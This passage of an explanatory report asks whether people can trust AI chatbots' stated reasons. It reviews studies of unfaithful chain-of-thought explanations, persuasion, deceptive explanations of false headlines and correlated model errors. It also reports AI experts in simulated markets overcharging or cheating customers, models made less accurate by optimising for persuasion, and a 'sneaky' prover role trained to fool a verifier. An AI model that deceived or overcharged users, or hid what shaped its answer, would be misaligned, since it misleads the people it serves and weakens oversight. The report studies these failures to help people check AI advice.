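DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, but DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without seeing R1's chain of thought. Of the texts people saw, only the full chain of thought could have contributed to the answer, and people found it the least helpful. It may not have reflected how R1 reached its answer either, but the ranking shows that people's sense of learning how an AI works is a poor guide to whether they are learning it.

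Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the chain of thought unhelpful. When they called it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Most answers with chains of thought rated unhelpful were wrong, so the participants' doubts were often justified. An unconvincing explanation can therefore be more informative than a convincing one, as with the imaginary adviser who nearly always sounds convincing.

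Similarly, the earlier paper *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that people who saw responses in isolation trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones, according to Palod and colleagues' summary. Chatbot users normally see only one explanation at a time.

### Short factual questions

Before current chatbots existed, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was right. Kim and colleagues tested whether this still holds when a language model writes the explanation.

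Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT-4o why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Some replies came with links to three sources.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
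|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

A ratio below 1 means that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely from the start. The changes between rows are more useful than the ratios. An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

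Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a correct answer alone, 71% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. The figures for wrong answers were almost the same, 65% and 28%, so explanations discouraged questions about as much when the answer was wrong.

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put Brazil at roughly half of the continent's total. Agreement with wrong answers was 70% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. People do notice contradictions, but most still accepted an answer that the explanation itself disproved. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had this flaw, and the researchers didn't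 introduce it deliberately, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of an AI's explanations and asked participants to estimate the probability that its answer was right. For one set of questions, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Some replies had no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

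Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. The researchers measured how often a person rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one. Guessing would achieve this 50% of the time. People did it 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

Language models assign an internal probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated whether each answer was right did so only about 59% to 60% of the time. When the researchers selected replies whose wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the internal probability, people's estimates improved, but their own answers to the questions did not.

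These were older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), and newer ones may express doubt differently. The effect of length probably depends less on the model, since people reading human-written explanations of psychological findings also preferred longer ones.

### Explanations for false claims

In the experiments described so far, the AI was sometimes wrong, either by accident or because the researchers chose cases where it was wrong. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an AI argues for something false on purpose. The researchers gave GPT-3 a headline and had it complete either "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", whichever was wrong. They then picked the better explanations, as someone running a misinformation campaign might.

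The 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then change their rating. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. An explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, or about 40%, so most of the harm came from the verdict itself.

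People found explanations that didn't logically support the verdict less credible, which fits the finding that laypeople can recognise a circular explanation. But noticing bad logic doesn't protect them against a valid argument from a false premise, because they can't tell that the premise is false without knowing the subject. People who scored higher on a test of resisting their first impulse weren't significantly less affected by the deceptive explanations.

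Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, though they hadn't planned this comparison. The difference may arise because someone who already believes a true headline can become only slightly more confident when an honest AI agrees, but much less confident when a deceptive one disagrees. The comparison doesn't show that false explanations are better written or more appealing.

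Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) report in *When AI Persuades* that more than 200 people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations nearly as much as right answers with ordinary ones.

### When explanations help

The LSAT experiment is the best evidence that an AI's explanation can help people catch its mistakes. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. Each group had only 20 people, but the differences were large:

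| What people saw with the answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that read ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than the AI alone. They must have rejected at least 47.5% of its wrong answers, so they accepted at most 52.5%, and the likelihood ratio is at least 1.7, higher than any in the study with exam problems. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

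This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything the reader needs to check the argument. A reader who is told that a conclusion follows from the second sentence can reread that sentence and see whether it does. The explanation can therefore be judged as an argument, even if it doesn't faithfully report how the AI reached its answer. A patient can't check a diagnosis this way, because the facts that would refute it are in a medical textbook or in his own body.

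An AI's written explanations did not improve people's accuracy on visual puzzles. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanations found the right answer only 16% of the time, the lowest figure of any group, though the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Written explanations may not suit visual puzzles well, but Cohen and colleagues also used a different, older model for these explanations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

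The fact-checking study found that explanations had no effect, helpful or harmful. Its 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents containing the evidence. They then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Depending on the group, people used the right verdicts 71% to 76% of the time and the wrong ones 32% to 39% of the time, but these differences between groups could be due to chance.

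All three groups had a likelihood ratio of about 2, probably because they could read the evidence for themselves. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. But explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking, since 83% of the group without explanations opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with them. Checking less did no measurable harm when the explanations quoted reasonably reliable evidence, but it might do harm if the explanations were wrong about what the evidence said.

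Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, report a more encouraging result. They showed people two AI responses to the same query, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. People trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with them.

The researchers made sure every explanation was true, and some explanations described the response's flaw. A poor response might come with a note saying that nobody could trace it to any source, or that it covered only one aspect of the topic. People took notice of these warnings, but in 135 of the 300 comparisons they still didn't prefer the better response. An ordinary chatbot can't provide this kind of note if it can't detect that its answer is poor. The sample was also very small, with only 21 participants, six of whom made 180 of the comparisons.

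The helpful explanations in these experiments gave readers something they could use to reject the answer: an argument they could check, an objection, or a plain statement of what was missing. Explanations that only supported the answer were less useful for spotting mistakes.

### How training can reward persuasion

Developers may make chatbots more persuasive without meaning to, because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies. This training rewards right answers when raters can check them, as with simple sums, but otherwise raters have to go by how convincing a reply seems. A model's ratings can then improve because it is right more often or because its mistakes have become harder to notice.

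Such ratings could be misleading. In the exam-problem study, people accepted 57% of the AI's answers when given no explanation and 66% when given a one-sided explanation. A developer who measured quality by acceptance would record an improvement of almost nine points, although half of the answers were wrong in both groups.

Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided explanations are so persuasive because models are trained on human ratings, though their experiment didn't test this. They cite research suggesting that such training can make models less accurate and more inclined to agree with users. If they are right, this training could also encourage the reply in the headache example, because a user who already suspects stress is likely to approve of an answer that blames stress.

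An experiment on political persuasion comes closer to a direct test. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

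The researchers used over 56,000 of these conversations to train a separate model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With open-source models, this increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points. It made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

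The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This procedure rewarded changes of opinion instead of good ratings, and it selected among a model's replies without changing the model, so it differs from ordinary training on approval. But it shows that replies can become less accurate when developers select for an effect on people who can't check what they read.

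The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence changed people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, but fewer than 10 when given other instructions. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far too short to check 25 claims. About two-fifths of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

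### AI against expert persuaders

People who consult both a chatbot and a human expert may find the chatbot more convincing even if the expert is right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants gave their opinion on a British policy question before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI.

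The AI changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 points more than people who had done best in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

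Forty-three of the debaters then had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage thus seems to come from how much it can write and how quickly, and perhaps much less from any special insight into people.

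In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These experiments can't show whether AI persuades people of false things more easily than true ones, because most policy questions have no agreed right answer. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which a chatbot's user normally doesn't do. But the experiments make Goldman's caution about quick, smooth replies more pressing, since a chatbot can produce such replies on any subject, for either side, at five times the length of a champion debater's. A patient who compares his doctor's two sentences with a chatbot's six paragraphs learns very little from the difference in length.

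## What would justify relying on an AI's stated reasons

A person can rely on an AI's answer without relying on its reasons. Someone who has found a chatbot's conversions from cups to grams right before has grounds for using the next one, whatever explanation comes with it. The reasons matter when they make him more confident in the answer or when he uses them to decide something else. The user who reads "no fever, normal vision" may believe more firmly that his headache is tension, and may also conclude that he should think again if he develops a fever. In the invented test results, he is right about the fever, since it did change the chatbot's answer, but very little supports his added confidence that the headache is tension.

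Whether a layperson should rely on an AI's stated reasons depends mostly on whether he can check them. If he can check them as an argument, it matters little whether they describe how the AI actually reached its answer. If he can't, they justify accepting the answer only if they reliably describe a process that usually produces right answers. Both claims need some qualification.

### Reasons a layperson can check

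Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, defend the first half for people who make decisions with an AI's advice. They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that its faithfulness is "largely irrelevant". In one of their examples, an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the route. The person can check the route in seconds, even though finding one may take a long search. If the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, even if the AI guessed it before drawing the route.

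Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. By their classification, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five cases, and the team did better in all five. The team did better in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

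The pattern is striking, but the classification depends on Fok and Weld's own judgement. For example, they count written rationales for logic questions as uncheckable, although readers could probably check ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions against the text. If researchers decide what counts as checkable after seeing the results, the theory can fit almost any findings, so a fair test would have them decide beforehand.

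The maze is also an unusually easy case, because a route that works proves there is a way through, whatever the AI left out. (A route that fails proves less, since another might work.) Most advice depends on weighing evidence, so an omission can change the conclusion. The user with the headache can check with a thermometer that he has no fever. But he can't check how strongly a normal temperature favours a tension headache, and he may not know that he should have mentioned the painkillers he takes every day. In Goldman's terms, the statement about his temperature is exoteric and the rest is esoteric.

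A person can check every fact in an explanation without checking the argument. The more the argument depends on which facts the speaker picked, the more the listener needs to know how she picked them, which is partly a question of faithfulness.

### Reasons he has to take on trust

Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. It seems reasonable to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Some philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, hold that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman doesn't settle whether that is right, but he points out that, either way, what listeners learn about a speaker can strengthen or destroy their reason to believe the speaker.

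Chatbot users have learned that a model can give as fluent a reason for a wrong answer as for a right one. The answer may still be well founded, but a fluent reason doesn't show that it is.

A faithful report would help here, but it isn't enough. Suppose the chatbot truthfully reports that it matched the user's symptoms to descriptions in medical texts. The user still needs to know whether this method usually diagnoses headaches correctly, which the report doesn't show. A faithful report is more useful on its own when the method is obviously bad, as when the chatbot explains its diagnosis with "you told me it was probably stress".

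Unfaithful reasons can also be informative, an exception to the second half of the claim. If a system's explanations became muddled whenever its answers were wrong, readers could use the muddle as a warning even if the explanations never described the system's calculation. But in the study with exam problems, even the best kind of explanation had a likelihood ratio of only 1.44. Users would also need to know the ratio for their own kind of question, and nobody publishes it.

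### What a benchmark score says about one question

Goldman thought that a track record might be the best evidence a novice can get. AI systems seem to have excellent track records on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to test them. But a user who reads a benchmark score is trusting the people who wrote the questions and marked the answers, whereas a driver can see for himself that his car starts.

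The questions may also be very different from his. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which contain the necessary facts and have one right option. His message about the headache has no options, may leave out the decisive fact, and includes a guess.

Suppose a system answers 950 of 1,000 health questions correctly, including only 30 of the 50 borderline cases in which the user plays down the symptoms. Its published score is 95%, but the relevant figure for someone who writes such a message is 60%. These figures are invented, but the Mount Sinai researchers found a weakness of this kind in ChatGPT Health.

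People also judge a chatbot by their own experience with it. They see whether its code runs or its directions lead to the station. But success at these tasks is weak evidence that its medical advice is accurate.

### Asking a second model

Goldman's test for agreement is whether the second adviser would be less likely to agree if the first were wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this by comparing the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

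Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A user who consults two of the best models therefore gets opinions that are less independent than the different brand names suggest.

In an extreme case, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 models did on six more.

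Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how strongly a wrong option attracts models in general. Two models that have little in common can make the same tempting mistake, just as two doctors can. To find out how alike the models are, researchers need to separate this effect from agreement caused by similarity between the models. Both causes make a second opinion less useful to the patient.

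Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated and their wrong choices random, the second would give the same wrong answer on only 6.7% of the questions the first got wrong, and agreement would raise the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 98%. Now suppose the second model fails on half of the questions that the first fails on, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. It would then repeat 30% of the first model's mistakes, and agreement would raise the chance only to 92%.

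That gain is still worth a minute's work. But the models in these studies all answered neutral questions. A user who pastes "It's probably stress" into two chatbots pushes both toward the same answer. It is better to leave the guess out, for the same reason that customers at a computer shop do better when they describe only the symptoms.

### Who can judge the system, and who profits from it

Goldman's novice can also ask a meta-expert, someone able to judge the experts. Researchers often use one AI model to mark another's answers, which is cheap, but the two models may make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers. A human specialist is a better judge of a chatbot's medical answers, but not of whether its stated reasons are faithful.

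A developer that sells access to a chatbot doesn't earn more from one diagnosis than from another, so it lacks the surgeon's financial incentive to recommend surgery. But it does gain if users come back, and they may come back to a chatbot that agrees with them, as Californian motorists came back to garages that passed their cars.

Other companies build products on these models, and they may have something to sell. Erlei mentions firms that already use conversational AI to guide or steer consumers' choices. Goldman's advice to ask who benefits is harder to follow here than with a mechanic, because the user may not know who gave the model its instructions.

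### Markets where the expert is an AI

Customers don't need honest reasons if the right rules protect them, such as a rule that a garage gets paid only if the car runs. Erlei tested whether this also holds when the expert is an AI. Human customers with a big or small problem chose among experts run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Erlei had instructed the model to earn as much as possible for the person it represented. One version had only the instructions, another also had data from simulated markets between AI systems, and a third had data from markets between people.

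| Rule | Share of possible gains achieved with human experts | With AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37–38% |
| Verifiability | 65% | 39–43% |
| Liability | 84% | 83–84% |

Without rules, 66% of customers went to a human expert, but only 44% to 50% went to an AI. Customers were right to be wary of the AI, because it always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Liability removed the difference in both participation and total gains, but it did not make the AI honest, since the AI charged every customer the higher price. In two of the three versions that price was 8, although competition should have brought it down to 5. Customers in those versions did worse than with human experts, while the people behind the AI did better. In the version with data from AI markets, the price was 6 and customers did better than with human experts.

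Under verifiability, the version with data from human markets charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. It made the same profit of 2 on each, which is normally a reasonable sign of honesty. Customers went to this AI about as often as they went to human experts (67% and 66%), but it gave all of them the cheap treatment, including those with a big problem. The model had matched the prices that people tend to set, but not their treatments. An explanation can likewise mislead a patient if it resembles a good doctor's but the treatment doesn't.

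Disclosing the AI's objective worked better. In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. With no other rules, these markets achieved 52% of the possible gains when customers couldn't see the objective and 74% when they could. With disclosure, the share of customers who picked a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who picked one told to maximise the total earnings of both sides rose from 20% to 58%.

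These customers had good reason to rely on the stated objective, because the researcher guaranteed that it was the AI's real instruction, and the AI behaved quite differently depending on which instruction it had. Users normally have no such guarantee when a company says that its chatbot puts them first.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.1, play both experts and customers. When they weren't told to care about the customer, the AI experts still tried to cheat if the rules let them. Over 16 rounds, more AI customers entered the market as prices fell, but they responded to how low the prices were and ignored which treatment was more profitable for the expert. Letting customers recognise experts who had treated them badly had only small and inconsistent effects. So people who ask an AI agent to choose an expert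 can't assume it will take the expert's incentives into account.

Liability works well in these markets because everyone can see whether the expert solved the problem. It could also work for some AI services, such as software that files a form which an office then accepts or rejects. It would work poorly for headache advice, because a wrong diagnosis may never be discovered. Even if the headache turns out to be serious, the user may struggle to show that the chatbot's reply delayed treatment, since he decided for himself not to see a doctor.

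The nearest equivalent to the old part in the trunk would be a record of the user's message, the company's instructions and any documents the system consulted. A second expert could examine this record and notice, for example, that the user had suggested the diagnosis. But the record would not show which of these inputs influenced the answer.

### Helping people check

The simplest aid is a link to a source, which made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the study with the AI called Theta. Fok and Weld expect a quoted passage to help when the question is factual and the reader trusts the source, because the passage can then establish the answer. A reliable medical website can confirm how a tension headache usually feels, but not that this user has one.

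Developers can also train models to write reasons that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began with a warning about the usual approach. They trained a model on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling right from wrong. They then tried a different method at OpenAI, which repeats two steps:

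1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that do.

The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and becomes harder to fool. Over several rounds, people also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used only the small model's judgements.

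This method differs from training on users' ratings, which can reward a convincing mistake. Here the helpful role gets no reward for such a mistake, and the verifier is trained to reject it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the method is meant to keep wrong answers from becoming as convincing as right ones. It isn't meant to make the solutions faithful, and Kirchner and colleagues say that a reader can check such a solution without knowing how the model reasoned.

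The more checkable model was less accurate than one trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at about 60% and 80%, respectively. They propose having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their test with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model they trained with a method similar to the original got only 22.3%, though they note that it may have done worse because it could not reason before writing its proof.

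Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer. It doesn't have to describe how the solver reached that answer, so in this report's sense it is a post-hoc explanation written by another system. This does no harm for a maths proof, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Both methods depend on training problems with known answers, which are much easier to find in school maths than in medicine. They also need a capable enough checker. When Kirchner and colleagues used a checker with one ten-thousandth of the larger model's computing effort, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. They suspect that verification may be impossible in principle if the checker is too limited. A patient may likewise be unable to check a difficult diagnosis, however clearly the model explains it.

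### Making people more careful

If people can't easily check an answer, a designer can at least try to stop them from accepting it too quickly. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to do this with 400 people. Participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the plain advice, a second also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw an argument but had to work out the conclusion themselves.

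The table shows results for LSAT questions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is the first figure divided by the second.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
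| With the conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But highlighting and leaving out the conclusion also seem to have made them less likely to follow right advice, so part of their effect was general wariness. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, and not in the bean task. Since Bo and colleagues compared ratios a dozen times across the two tasks, one significant improvement could be due to chance. They also expect people to start ignoring a reminder that appears on every answer.

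Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had judged the advice correctly. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice.

The highlighting may have worked poorly because it marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, which is the wrong kind of uncertainty. A model can split probability between "doctor" and "physician" while assigning a high probability to every word of a false diagnosis. Users need *calibrated* uncertainty, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But a system that is well calibrated on exam questions can be overconfident about headaches, so users would need evidence of calibration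 on questions like theirs.

### Outside auditors

Laypeople can't run most of these tests, so they need someone independent to run them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. It adds that OpenAI has also said it will let outsiders evaluate its models.

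This answers some of Goldman's worries about interests. METR can publicly challenge a redaction, though it can't reveal what the redaction covers. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that critics see this as a threat to independence. Anthropic is also setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish.

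In these audits, METR will report on risks, incidents and safety practices, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The audits aren't designed to tell a patient whether to believe a diagnosis, but an auditor with similar access could run the tests a patient needs. It could send a chatbot thousands of realistic health messages, with and without the user's own guess, and publish how often the guess changed the advice and how often the chatbot's explanation included that influence.

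The admission rate would have to be high to be useful. In the earlier calculation, a rate of 70% still left an 11% chance that the user's remark had changed a reply that didn't mention it. At 95%, that chance would fall to about 2%, and a user could reasonably take the omission as a sign that his remark hadn't affected the reply. The test would have to cover the final replies that users see, and auditors would have to repeat it when the developer changed the model.

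### Deciding about the headache

How much evidence a user needs depends on what he would lose if the answer were wrong. As a rough rule, it makes sense to skip a further check if

> chance that the answer is wrong × harm if it is wrong < cost of checking

If a spoiled cake is five times as bad as having to look up a conversion, a chatbot that is wrong less than one time in five is good enough. If missing a serious illness is 1,000 times as bad as an afternoon at the doctor's, the chance of missing one has to be below 1 in 1,000.

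A user can reasonably follow a chatbot's advice without trusting its stated reasons when a mistake would do little harm, the user would notice it in time to correct it, and the chatbot is usually right about similar things. Advice to spend a quiet evening at home with a dull headache, and to see a doctor if it persists or gets worse, roughly meets these conditions.

Deciding not to see a doctor about a sudden headache much worse than any before, or one that won't go away, is a high-stakes decision. The reasons could justify it if the user could check the whole argument, including what it leaves out. Otherwise he would need all of the remaining conditions in this table:

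| Condition | Met today for the headache? |
|---|---|
| The user can check the whole argument | No. He can check his temperature but not the medicine. |
| Independent tests show that the system is accurate on messages like his | Not shown. In tests of ChatGPT Health, playing down the symptoms shifted the advice in borderline cases. |
| Published tests show that its replies name what changed the advice | No. In Young's tests with multiple-choice questions, most final answers left out the hint. |
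| Auditors can repeat these tests on the current version | Not for this purpose. Audits with this kind of access have begun, but they cover other risks. |
| Someone independent can catch a mistake in time | Yes, if he sees a doctor. A second chatbot is only partly independent. |

He can clearly meet only the last condition, and meeting it means seeing the doctor. So the chatbot's stated reasons don't justify staying away when the stakes are high. Its answer might be right, and it might even prove highly accurate on such messages, but he has no good evidence of that yet.

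He can still use the reply. He can take his temperature, ask the chatbot what else would change its advice, and tell the doctor about anything that applies to him. He can also describe the headache again in a new conversation without mentioning stress. If the chatbot no longer blames tension, his guess probably produced the first diagnosis, though replies vary and he may need to try more than once. If it still blames tension, his guess probably made little difference, but the diagnosis could still be wrong.
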